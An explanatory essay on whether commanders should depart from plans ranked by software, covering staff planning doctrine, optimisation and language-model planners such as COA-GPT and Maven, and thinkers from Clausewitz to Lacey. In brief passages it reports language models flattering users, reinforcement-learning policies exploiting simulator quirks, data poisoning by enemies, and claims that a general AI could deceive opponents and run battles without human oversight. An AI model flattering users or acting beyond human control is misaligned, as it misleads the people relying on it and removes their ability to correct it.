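# Human judgement and algorithmic optimisation in military planning and command

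## What does a planning staff do, and what does a planning algorithm do?

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission into an order that its units can carry out. A commander leads the headquarters and has the authority to decide. A staff of officers, each responsible for a field such as intelligence, operations or supply, prepares the decision, usually by working out several courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out who does what, where, when and why. Many headquarters now also have planning tools, software that generates, adds detail to, compares or ranks courses of action. The course of action that a tool ranks first is its computed plan, and a commander who chooses something else departs from it. Soldiers and researchers disagree about when, if ever, a commander should depart from the computed plan.

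Some terms in that disagreement come from doctrine, the principles an army teaches. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Mission command depends on it, because superiors give the purpose and leave subordinates to choose how to achieve it. Operational art means arranging battles and other actions into a campaign that serves a strategic aim. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, places it between tactics and strategy, where reinforcing one effort may win a local success but exhaust the force too early. Hochfellner counts systematic method as part of operational art, along with experience, creativity and judgement.

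### A brigade attack, from mission to order

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of several thousand soldiers, to seize a road junction on the far side of a river. A US brigade would plan the attack using the seven-step military decision-making process, described in the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020).

When the staff receives a mission, it collects maps, orders and current figures on its own units. The commander decides how to divide the available time. The headquarters usually keeps no more than a third and leaves the rest for the battalions to make their own plans. It sends them a warning order so that they can start.

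Mission analysis is mostly staff work. The officers break the division's order into stated tasks (seize the junction) and implied tasks (cross the river). The intelligence officer leads a study of the ground, the weather and the enemy. The staff must turn every fact into an action. In the guide's worked example, a brigade holds 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for 24 more hours of manoeuvre, so its planners request another 400,000 and set a limit of advance in case the fuel comes late. The commander states the intent, gives guidance for the planning and approves the criteria the staff will later use to compare plans.

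The staff then develops courses of action. It compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, distributes forces and draws each option as a sketch with a written statement. In this example, two options remain. In the ford plan, the brigade crosses upstream at a shallow place and attacks the junction from the flank. In the bridge plan, it fights its way across the main bridge and advances straight up the road.

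The staff then analyses the plans, in practice by running a war game. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries, within reason, to win. An operations officer moves the brigade, the logisticians check whether supplies would last, the personnel section and the surgeon estimate casualties, and a legal adviser reviews each plan under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff uses the results to compare the plans, commonly in a table of scores, and recommends one.

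Only the commander can approve a plan. The U.S. Army describes the best course of action as one that fits the commander's intent and tolerance of risk and strikes an acceptable balance among the criteria, a much looser standard than having the highest score. The commander may accept the recommended plan, change it, reject every plan, or give the staff a new one to develop. The one outside check is that the division commander must consent to any risk that might endanger the division's mission. Finally, the staff writes the order and the commander approves it.

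Commanders were free to depart from a ranking of plans long before software produced one. Staffs also do not always follow the manual. When time is very short, the commander can direct the staff to develop a single plan, which the guide describes as often intuitive, and war-game it mentally. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, found staffs in the habit of producing one directed plan "with two throwaways". A fair comparison would test a planning tool against both that habit and the full procedure.

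### What "optimal" means

A plan is optimal if, in a model of the situation, it scores best on a stated objective function among the plans that satisfy stated constraints. The objective function is the quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the chance of success or the expected losses. Constraints such as limited fuel, too few boats or a deadline rule out some plans. The numbers come from a model because planners can't test the attack beforehand. If X is the set of plans that satisfy the constraints and f(x) is the loss that the model predicts for plan x, then a plan x* in X is optimal when f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every x in X.

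Suppose the model predicts 40 casualties and 30 hours for the ford plan, and 70 casualties and 18 hours for the bridge plan. The algorithm will select the ford plan if it is told to minimise casualties and the bridge plan if it is told to minimise time.

| Request to the tool | Ford plan | Bridge plan | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest casualties | 40 | 70 | Ford |
| Least time | 30 hours | 18 hours | Bridge |
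| Lowest total, counting an hour as 2 casualties | 100 | 106 | Ford |
| Lowest total, counting an hour as 3 casualties | 130 | 124 | Bridge |
| Fewest casualties, finishing within 24 hours | Ruled out | 70 | Bridge |

The ranking flips where an hour is worth 2.5 casualties. That rate can't be calculated from terrain or enemy strength, so a person has to set it, and their choice almost determines the plan. The last row also matters, because if the extra fuel never arrives, the brigade can manoeuvre for only 24 hours, which rules out the ford plan however many lives it would have saved.

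The figure of 40 casualties may also reflect a choice to average over possible outcomes. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the ford is shallow, with 30 casualties, and a 20% chance that the river is in flood, with 80. The expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40, although neither outcome has 40 casualties. A different river forecast would change the expected loss. The enemy is harder to forecast than the river. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those about human behaviour, for which analysts lack accurate models and good data.

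Staffs face the same difficulty when they compare plans by hand. One common method ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and adds up the ranks, so that the lowest total wins. On casualties and time, the ford and bridge plans tie at three points each. If fuel is added as a third criterion and the bridge plan burns one gallon less, it wins by four points to five. The U.S. Army warns planners that this method can make one gallon of fuel count as much as one casualty, and offers an alternative that gives the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100 and the others a proportionate score. With only two plans, though, every score is still 0 or 100, so a one-gallon difference still determines the winner. Weighting the criteria can correct this if the staff chooses the weights well. In 2016 the Army amended its manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014),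 to correct errors in how to weight the criteria.

### Four ways in which software produces a plan

The word "optimal" properly belongs to one family of algorithms, mathematical optimisation. An analyst writes each decision as a variable, such as a 1 if a given artillery battery fires at a given target and a 0 if it does not. The analyst then writes the constraints as inequalities (no battery takes two targets at once, none fires more shells than it has) and the objective as a sum, such as the value of each target multiplied by the chance of destroying it. A program called a solver searches the combinations, discarding whole groups of them when it can show that none beats the best solution found so far. It can finish with a proof that no better solution exists. George Dantzig developed a founding method of the field in 1947 while working on planning problems for the US Air Force. Optimisation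 suits the allocation of trucks, aircraft and ammunition, but a whole attack against an enemy who reacts is much harder to express this way.

Rule-based planners imitate what experts already do, using doctrine that programmers have encoded as rules. For example, to take a defended position behind a minefield, a force must breach the minefield, and to do that it must first suppress the defenders and screen the site with smoke. The program breaks the mission into smaller tasks until a unit can perform each one, and then assigns units to the tasks. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe such systems as easy to interpret, since an officer can trace a plan back to the rules behind it. The resulting plan follows doctrine, but to find the best plan, the program would also need a way to score plans and a search over alternatives.

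In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly commands a simulated force and learns from the outcomes. It receives a numerical reward, perhaps a large one for holding the junction, minus a small penalty for each vehicle lost. Over many thousands of simulated battles, it adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, in ways that tend to raise the total reward. The reward is the objective function, and the simulator is the model. The learned policy may be very strong in the simulator, but training does not normally provide proof that no better policy exists, and a policy can come to depend on a quirk of the simulator that is absent at a real river. It is also hard to see why a learned system prefers one move to another, a common criticism that Park and colleagues repeat.

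A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and reason, and so can draft plans. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. A planner supplies the mission, the forces, the terrain and perhaps some doctrine, and the model returns courses of action and, if asked, compares them and recommends one. The US Army's experimental version is COA-GPT. Officers can show it what they want by drawing on a shared map, and its developers hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

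A language model's recommendation is usually not the solution of any stated optimisation problem. If an officer asks for the plan with the fewest casualties, the model will write an answer that may be excellent, but nobody has defined the set of permissible plans, computed the losses for each and checked that no other plan does better. Training optimised the model's prediction of text and then its success on tasks or approval from graders, not this brigade's losses. The answer may also change from one run to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. The model they used, GPT-4 Turbo, is now far out of date, but variation between runs is still normal wherever a model picks its words partly at random. Current models can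 also write and run an optimisation program. The answer then solves a stated problem, and an officer can inspect the objective and constraints, which the model may have chosen if the staff did not.

### What headquarters use in late 2026

The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect and track objects in images from aircraft and satellites. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport) had licences for it. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg,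 ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. His memo puts AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of the plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*).

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO personnel and their partners built more than 50 applications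 in it during 2025. France has been testing its own command system, Arcadia, in response to Maven, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

Officials mostly describe Maven as a way to combine data and act on it faster. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders speak of faster targeting and better, quicker decisions, and have extended the system to logistics, readiness and budgeting. NATO calls it a platform that connects command and control systems. The general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre mentions a narrower use in a 2026 exercise, where Maven automated the scripting and the responses of the opposing force. Planning is also among the announced purposes, and appears in the headline of Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). But no official claims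 in these statements that Maven ranks complete courses of action and picks the best. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for shared awareness is fundamentally different from one for command and control, and wondered which of the two Maven would become.

Other projects are closer to planning tools in the strict sense. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, which combines language models, simulations and interactive wargaming for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe (Defense One, 2025). Its stated uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre. COA-GPT, by contrast, was still a research platform when the Army took it to a large experiment in California in July 2026.

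### Two kinds of departure

In the river example, a tool that minimises expected casualties might rank the ford plan first, and the commander may still order the bridge plan. Perhaps the division intends to pass another brigade up that road before the enemy can close it, and saving twelve hours is worth thirty more casualties. Or perhaps a scout has just reported rain in the hills, and the commander no longer believes the tool's figures for the ford. In both cases, the commander accepts an option that scores lower, and the case for doing so rests on something that the objective, the constraints or the model left out or got wrong.

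A commander may also depart from the computed plan because the enemy can anticipate it. The defenders can study the same river, and if they have similar software they may well work out that the attacker would expect the fewest casualties at the ford and move their guns to cover it. The prediction of 40 casualties applies only if they have not done so. To keep the enemy uncertain, the commander may make a feint at the bridge while the main force crosses at the ford, or choose between the two crossings at random. The feint keeps the computed plan as the main effort but diverts troops from it. The random choice, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, will sometimes send the brigade over the crossing with the worse score. Whether that counts against the tool depends on how its designers modelled the enemy. If they modelled an enemy who anticipates and reacts, the tool may itself recommend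 a mixed strategy, and a commander who follows it exactly will be unpredictable.

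## Why do many military thinkers say command cannot be reduced to calculation?

Military thinkers argued against planning by formula long before software could rank plans. Their successors often combine several arguments into one appeal to the human element, which makes the arguments hard to test. Some are about what present machines lack, some about what no calculation could supply, and some about how commanders ought to behave whatever machines can do. Progress in AI affects each kind differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

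### War on paper

The text that later writers quote most is *On War* by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon. In it, Clausewitz argued against theorists who wanted to conduct war by formula. One school reduced war to bringing superior numbers to a certain point at a certain time. Another theorist reduced it to the angle an army forms with its base of supply. Clausewitz complained that such theorists looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, counted only material things, and described one side's actions as if the other side would not respond. The same complaints would apply to a carelessly designed planning tool. In the river example, it might give a single figure for the march to the ford, ignore the brigade's exhaustion and assume that the defenders stay where they are.

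Clausewitz calls the gap between a plan and its execution "friction". He compares it to what happens when a traveller expects an easy end to the day's journey but finds no horses at the post station, a bad road and a dark night. Equally small problems hold up an army. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion appears as one object on a map but consists of many people, any of whom can delay it.

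A computer can account for part of this friction. Suppose an attack needs ten things to go right, and each has a 95% chance, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a plan can fail about two times in five even though each step looks safe. A tool can calculate this and also allow for rain that delays everybody at once. But it can only account for mishaps its designers thought of, and Clausewitz makes the stronger claim that friction produces incidents nobody could have calculated. A general can't list those in advance either. In Clausewitz's account, experience teaches a general not to expect precision, and planners can build some of that caution into a tool by requiring spare time and reserves.

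Clausewitz is less hostile to mathematics than the usual quotations suggest. He writes that the mathematical finds no sure basis in war, which he likens to a gambling game. But probability theory began with gambling, and in the same chapter he has each side estimate the other's intentions by the laws of probability. He rules out certainty, and an estimated 80% chance that a ford is shallow is consistent with that, though an officer looking at a ranked list may forget that the output is uncertain.

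More information does not always help. Clausewitz thought that three-quarters of the facts on which action in war depends are uncertain. New reports arrive bit by bit, and they often make a commander less sure of the plan without providing enough information to make a new one. Modern headquarters can have the same problem, even with far more sensors.

Clausewitz also gives great weight to moral forces, such as courage, the spirit of an army, the will of its general and the effect of a victory or a defeat. He insists that these "will neither be brought into numbers nor into classes". Yet in his chapter on theory he allows that experience gives them a certain objective value. Everyone knows what surprise does to troops, he observes, and everyone pursues more boldly once the enemy has turned his back. If every officer knows a regularity, a model can at least approximate it, for instance by raising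 the chance that a surprised unit breaks. Judging one particular battalion on a given night is much harder, because its colonel may know that it is close to breaking, but the tool can't account for this unless someone enters the information.

Clausewitz thought command was harder to reduce to calculation at higher ranks. In the lower ranks there are fewer ends and means to consider, and many of the facts can be seen directly. He therefore thought it easier to make a theory for tactics than for strategy, and believed that only the commander-in-chief had to rely almost entirely on genius. This view is compatible with letting software plan a supply convoy.

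### Seeing the whole situation

Clausewitz wants a commander to have *coup d'oeil* (French for "glance"), a quick grasp of a whole situation, because facts are missing and time is short. He defines it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long examination and reflection.

This definition leaves some room for machines, because if long examination would reveal the same truth, a machine that works faster might find it in time. Clausewitz agrees with Napoleon that many of a general's questions would make mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. Generals need intuition partly because they can't stop to solve such problems. The argument about speed doesn't cover truths that ordinary reflection would never reach, but Clausewitz does not say how common those are. He also pairs *coup d'oeil* with resolution, the courage to act on a faint glimpse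 of the truth and take responsibility for it, which faster computing does not provide.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described decision-making as a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act, now known as the OODA loop. He gave most weight to orientation in his briefings, which Johnson (2022) revisits in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, although soldiers often cite the loop as an argument for speed. By orientation, Boyd meant the picture of the world that people form from their heredity, culture, previous experience and current circumstances. This picture shapes what they observe, decide and do.

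Suppose two commanders learn that the defenders have moved their guns away from the ford. One has fought this enemy before and suspects a trap, while the other sees an opening. If the second commander is wrong, a faster loop only makes the mistake happen sooner. Software can make the same kind of mistake, since its training data and its designers' assumptions affect which facts it treats as relevant. Johnson reports that critics find the loop too simple and too hard to falsify, and defends it as a helpful analogy. That defence seems fair, but an analogy can't prove that only humans can orient.

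In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026), Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that *coup d'oeil* develops through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that AI in headquarters erodes it in three ways. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The second is what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which every headquarters relies on similar models and fewer people think differently enough to notice a deception. The third is "delegated infopolitik", their term for political and ethical choices hidden in a system's design. For example, a programmer might set how many casualties are acceptable to save an hour, and the commander might never see the figure.

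Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong, though their case does not depend on machines giving bad advice. But the research measures only how people respond to advice when they receive it. To show that a skill decays over a career, researchers would have to compare officers who trained with planning tools against officers who trained without them.

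*Coup d'oeil* may also not be the right name for what officers might lose. Rapin, in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil*, reads it as an extraordinary intuition found in geniuses, distinct from the tact of judgement. Clausewitz uses "tact" for an experienced officer's sense that a certain course will not work, and he thought it came from practice. If Rapin is right, most officers risk losing tact rather than *coup d'oeil*. This barely reduces the worry, because an army needs far more officers with tact than geniuses.

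### Why a bad road can be the good choice

Clausewitz's complaint about one-sided theories became the centre of *Strategy*, a book by the American strategist Edward Luttwak first published in 1987. Luttwak maintains that conflict follows a paradoxical logic. His best-known example is an attacker who must choose between a good road and a bad one. In war, he writes in a passage quoted by Hungarian Conservative, "a bad road can be good precisely because it is bad". The defenders expect the attacker to take the better road, so they may leave the worse one lightly guarded. *The Paradoxes of War*, a review in Reason, points out that the bad road also disables vehicles, tires troops and delays the attacker. Luttwak finds the same logic at every level, from grand strategy down to combat tactics.

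Choosing a bad road over a good one is paradoxical only if the planner ignores the enemy, and a calculation can include the enemy. In an invented example, an attacker would lose 5 vehicles on the good road if nobody guarded it and 40 if the enemy did. On the bad road, which the enemy leaves open, the attacker would lose 15 to breakdowns. A tool that ignores the enemy compares losses of 5 and 15 and ranks the good road first. If its designers add a forecast that the enemy will guard the good road, it compares 40 and 15 and ranks the bad road first.

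The problem becomes harder when the defenders also know Luttwak's argument and guard the bad road. The attacker may then return to the good one, the defenders may expect that, and so on. The attacker's best answer may be a mixed strategy, which means choosing a road at random, but the odds for each road must still be calculated. Luttwak's argument is therefore a strong objection to tools that assume a passive enemy, but a weak one to tools that model how an enemy reacts.

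The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute raised a different doubt about Luttwak in the foreword to a monograph on his book. It asked where the logic of policy fits in if war has a logic of its own. An undefended road, for example, is of little use if the government has no reason to send an army where it leads.

### Who decides what counts as better

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make an economic case for judgement. They distinguish prediction, which uses available information to fill in what is missing, from judgement, which specifies what is valuable and how much. They argue that easier prediction increases the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

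In the river example, a better model could improve the predictions of casualties and hours at each crossing, but someone must still judge how many casualties an hour is worth. That judgement depends on what the division wants to do with the junction, and ultimately on what the government wants from the war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay do not conclude that people must make every decision. If a commander can say in advance which action suits which conditions, a machine can apply that judgement many times over. They expect the best division of labour to depend on the data and on how hard the judgement is:

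| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Planning is in the shared box, so their argument supports a staff that uses a planning tool and checks it. In their later article *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) warn that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement that commercial AI depends on. They also expect a clever enemy, who has reason to make both worse, to poison the data, spread disinformation or change the problem that the AI has learned to solve.

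One weakness of the division is that a machine can also predict judgements. A commander could say whether finishing twelve hours sooner is worth thirty more casualties, then answer twenty variations of the question, and the machine could use those answers to estimate the commander's answer to a new one. As these estimates improve, the commander has to specify less in advance. The commander would still have to authorise the choice, because a correct prediction of an order is not an order, but might no longer be needed to work it out.

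Boyd's account also makes it harder to separate machine prediction from human judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay put prediction at the "orient" step and judgement at the "decide" step. For Boyd, orientation already affects the decision, because people who see the empty gun positions as a trap have begun to decide what to do about them. Johnson therefore expects the boundary between prediction and judgement to blur in practice.

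This affects mission command. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that generals can keep more control when they can write down their judgements in advance, but must leave more to junior officers when judgement depends on local detail. Johnson fears that armies will centralise even where they shouldn't, because senior officers with live battlefield data will want to direct small units themselves, as "tactical generals". Junior officers would then get less practice at making decisions, which they would need if the enemy jammed the radios and they had to manage alone.

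### Reasoning from few and novel facts

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Hunter and Bowen argue that command requires abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. They do not think that more data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy withdrew on 40 of the last 50 nights when its guns fell silent, an inductive reasoner puts the chance of a withdrawal tonight at about 80%. Abduction looks for the explanation that best fits the facts at hand. If the guns are silent and fresh tracks lead towards the bridge, the enemy may have moved the guns there. Forming this hypothesis doesn't require a record of earlier nights. In war, the important cases often have no precedent, and for some there is hardly any data. Johnson gives the example of nuclear brinkmanship, where an AI would have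 to learn from simulations.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is weakest where they infer how a system can reason from how it learns. People also learn from past experience, yet they are capable of abduction. A current language model learned from existing text, but an officer can describe the silent guns and the tracks to it and get several competing explanations, including a trap. Testing would have to show whether those explanations are good enough to act on, and the result may change with the next model. Hunter and Bowen were writing about narrow AI, built for particular tasks. In a note, they treat general AI as science fiction and report, citing a former insider, that no known research programme could lead to it. That was a bold assumption to build on in 2023, and it looks weaker now.

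Researchers at the US Army War College extend the argument to generative AI in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, but they define abduction differently, as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". This makes the claim harder to refute but less useful. A general and a machine can both make a choice without knowing what is unknowable, and the definition gives no reason to expect the general to choose better.

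Hunter and Bowen also make a mathematical argument based on undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such problems. If a card game is beyond complete calculation, war presumably is too. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible position. A program could still play most positions well, and the theorem gives human players no way round the limit. A brigade commander who has to choose a river crossing by dawn needs a good plan for that one river, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm finding one.

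### Marathon, Little Round Top and D-Day

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Army officer Antonio Salinas and intelligence scholar David Gioe argue that some decisive victories came from risks that no modern algorithm would have recommended. They give three historical examples.

At Marathon in 490 BCE, about 10,000 Athenians and allies faced more than 20,000 Persians. The Athenians left the high ground, charged and won. At Gettysburg in 1863, Colonel Joshua Chamberlain held the end of the Union line on Little Round Top with about 350 men. When they had almost run out of ammunition, he ordered a bayonet charge that broke the Confederate attack. In June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings in a short break between storms, although many staff officers wanted to wait.

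Salinas and Gioe imagine a decision tool marking the charge at Marathon in red, for high risk and low probability. This is a guess, because they did not run a tool on Marathon or their other two cases, and their own account gives reasons to doubt it. The Athenians had heavier armour and a formation suited to close fighting, and by charging they prevented the Persians from relying on arrows and cavalry. A combat model can include all of these factors. A model that only counted soldiers would have recommended against the charge, through the same error for which Clausewitz mocked the theorists of superior numbers.

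Proponents of this view think an algorithm would have recommended withdrawal at Little Round Top. But Chamberlain's orders were to hold the hill "at all hazards", and a tool that treated the order as a constraint would have ruled withdrawal out. Without cartridges, the regiment could not keep holding the hill by fire, so a charge was one of the few options left. Their case is stronger on how the charge affected the enemy. It so surprised the commander of the 15th Alabama that he thought Chamberlain had received reinforcements, and it's hard to see how anyone, with or without a computer, could have put a reliable probability on that.

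D-Day is the weakest of the three examples, because Eisenhower had a better forecast than the Germans. The Allies had weather data from the Atlantic and detected a break of about 36 hours in the storm. German meteorologists, who lacked that data, expected the storm to last for days, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. Eisenhower also had to consider the risks of waiting, since the secret might get out and the Germans would have more time to strengthen the beach defences. A tool asked to find the calmest sea would probably recommend delay, but it might well recommend going if the staff asked for the best chance of a successful landing and included the risks of waiting.

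A more general problem with arguing from famous victories is survivorship bias: people remember the successes and forget the failures. Salinas and Gioe concede this and name three audacious operations that most collections of great gambles leave out: Gallipoli, the failed Allied landings in Turkey in 1915; Market Garden, the failed attempt in 1944 to open a route across the Rhine with airborne troops; and Barbarossa, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union.

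If 100 commanders each take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success, about ten will win. If only those ten get into the textbooks, a cadet will read ten stories of bold decisions that succeeded against the odds, even though the odds were right. A fair test would need risky decisions chosen without regard to their outcomes, and a tool whose designers did not know those outcomes. Clausewitz would probably have approved of such a test. He preferred cool heads to fiery ones, and although he accepted that a man who acts without reflection may sometimes hit on the right course, he held that "it is the average result which indicates the existence of military genius".

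Salinas and Gioe's claim about institutions still stands because it doesn't depend on the three battles. They point out that an army that cares most about protecting its troops will build that preference into its tools. If an inquiry then uses the tool's odds to fault a commander whose bold plan failed, other commanders will learn to be cautious. Salinas and Gioe want changes in training and promotion to prevent this. They accept that AI could have the opposite effect, since a commander who better understands the enemy's weaknesses may take risks that would otherwise seem reckless.

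### Which of these claims could better AI refute?

Progress in AI can refute claims about what machines cannot do at present, such as that software cannot reason about novel situations, allow for morale or recognise when a risk is worth taking. These claims can be tested by giving officers and machines the same unfamiliar problems and comparing the results. Johnson limits the argument to narrow AI and concedes that a general AI could complete the OODA loop without human help, and could deceive and overwhelm any human opponent. Anyone who relies on such claims has to keep checking them, and those from 2020, 2022 and 2023 are already old.

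Some limits apply to all calculation, so better AI can't remove them. Facts alone don't determine how many casualties to accept to save an hour. A forecast can't use information that nobody has, and no algorithm can solve an undecidable problem in every case. The last two limits apply to commanders as much as to computers, so they justify keeping reserves and some modesty about any plan, but they aren't a reason to prefer the commander's. A commander has a better reason to depart from the tool's plan when he or she has information that the tool lacks, such as the condition of a tired battalion, or has the authority to decide what the operation is for.

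Other claims are about what commanders ought to do. *Fighting with Data* (2026), from the US Army War College Press, recommends systems that preserve responsibility and encourage critical inquiry, and does not predict an advantage from replacing military judgement with faster computation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to keep practising independent judgement. A better planning tool would not prove either recommendation wrong, but it could make them more dangerous to follow. If the computed plan usually saves lives, a commander who rejects it to stay in practice puts soldiers' lives at risk, and would do better to practise in exercises.

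## Why do others say commanders should rely on algorithmic plans?

If a planning tool usually finds a better plan than the commander would, the commander needs a good reason each time they depart from its plan. Suppose that in 100 decisions the tool's plan would turn out better 70 times and the commander's own plan 30 times. A commander who departs 20 times, on a feeling unrelated to which plan is better, will choose the worse plan in about 14 of those cases. Departing helps only if the commander can tell when their own plan is better, and people who favour reliance doubt that most commanders can. They argue that a tool works faster, examines more options and isn't subject to fatigue or wishful thinking, and that a commander who doesn't rely on one could lose to an enemy who does.

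### What a tool can do that a tired staff cannot

If the attack on the road junction starts in 24 hours, the brigade's staff may spend 8 of them on its own planning and leave the battalions 16. A tool that did that planning in one hour would leave the battalions 23 hours to scout the river and rehearse the crossing. The staff could also plan again if the defenders moved their guns. A fast plan can therefore be the better choice even if slower planning would have produced a slightly higher-scoring one.

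Speed also lets a tool examine more options. Suppose each of the brigade's three battalions could use any of four crossing places and start at any of six times. Each battalion then has 24 possibilities, and the three together have 24³, or 13,824. A staff has time to war-game only a few of these, but a tool could score them all, including odd ones that a staff would discard at a glance. The benefit depends on the quality of the model.

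Planners on their third night without sleep make mistakes, and they may defend a plan because they have spent two days on it or because the commander likes it. Software doesn't tire and has no career to protect. But its plans can still reflect wishful thinking, for instance if a hopeful officer enters too shallow a depth for a ford. Language models may also flatter their users. The South China Morning Post reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called this tendency a "severe threat". Models can be biased even without flattery. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. On average, each model overestimated the probability that the event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. These models were from GPT-4o's generation, and current ones may do better, but an army would have to test each new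 model.

The argument about the enemy builds on the other three. If the tools do give faster and better plans, a commander who insists on understanding every plan may lose to one who doesn't. This makes it riskier to refuse good tools, but it adds no evidence that the tools are good. The same reasoning can lead two rivals to rely on software more than either wants.

### War faster than human thought

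James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the arguments about speed and rivalry furthest. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any country that keeps humans "in the loop" (approving actions) or "on the loop" (watching and able to intervene) will lose. He assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, or a military version close to it.

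Lacey imagines thousands of drone swarms attacking at once. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones at the first, software agents can reassign some of the other 9,000, and higher-level agents may move forces in from another region. No human could follow this, so people would do their work beforehand. Humans would still decide whether to start a war. Staff officers and AI would together write a commander's intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long, which the machines would follow for the whole war without further orders from the commander.

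How well Lacey's argument applies depends on how long the action itself takes. Suppose the brigade needs six hours to drive to the ford. With eight hours of planning, it arrives after fourteen hours. Cutting the planning to ten minutes saves nearly eight hours, but cutting it further to a microsecond saves only ten minutes more, and a commander could use those ten minutes to read the plan. The argument is much stronger for defending computer networks or directing drones, where the action takes seconds.

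The very long intent is another difficulty. In current doctrine the intent is short because subordinates fill the gaps with their own judgement. Lacey's machines would take moral considerations into account only if someone had written them into the intent, so its writers would have to foresee nearly everything. Lacey also warns that AGI systems may collapse when they encounter something outside their training data. If they do, the side whose officers can still step in has an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that this side must lose.

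Lacey still leaves people to decide what the war is for, but M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, asks whether strategic judgement has to be human. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), Smith defines strategy as working out how means relate to ends in order to achieve political goals, when the other side reacts and much is uncertain. Smith deliberately leaves open who or what does the reasoning, though this is not evidence that a machine strategist exists. Smith distinguishes judgement from intelligence (the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information) and expects judgement to become more important as machine intelligence becomes abundant. Goldfarb and Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about prediction, but Smith treats it as an open question whether AI could eventually exercise the judgement too. If it could, a commander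 would still have the authority to depart from a computed plan, but would need a reason other than AI's lack of judgement to think the departure wise.

### What Chinese military writers say

The United States' most capable rival in such a race is China, whose official military newspaper has repeatedly rejected machine command. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily wrote that AI should enhance human decision-makers, not replace them. It argued that AI works within predefined algorithmic boundaries and often lacks originality, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The newspaper's preferred model, which DT Next reports as "humans plan and AI executes", would leave little room for a tool that chooses the plan.

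Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that whenever PLA Daily discusses AI and command, it assures readers that machines may sort sensor data and draft options, but that final authority and responsibility belong to the human commander. Lim doubts that the newspaper can keep this promise.

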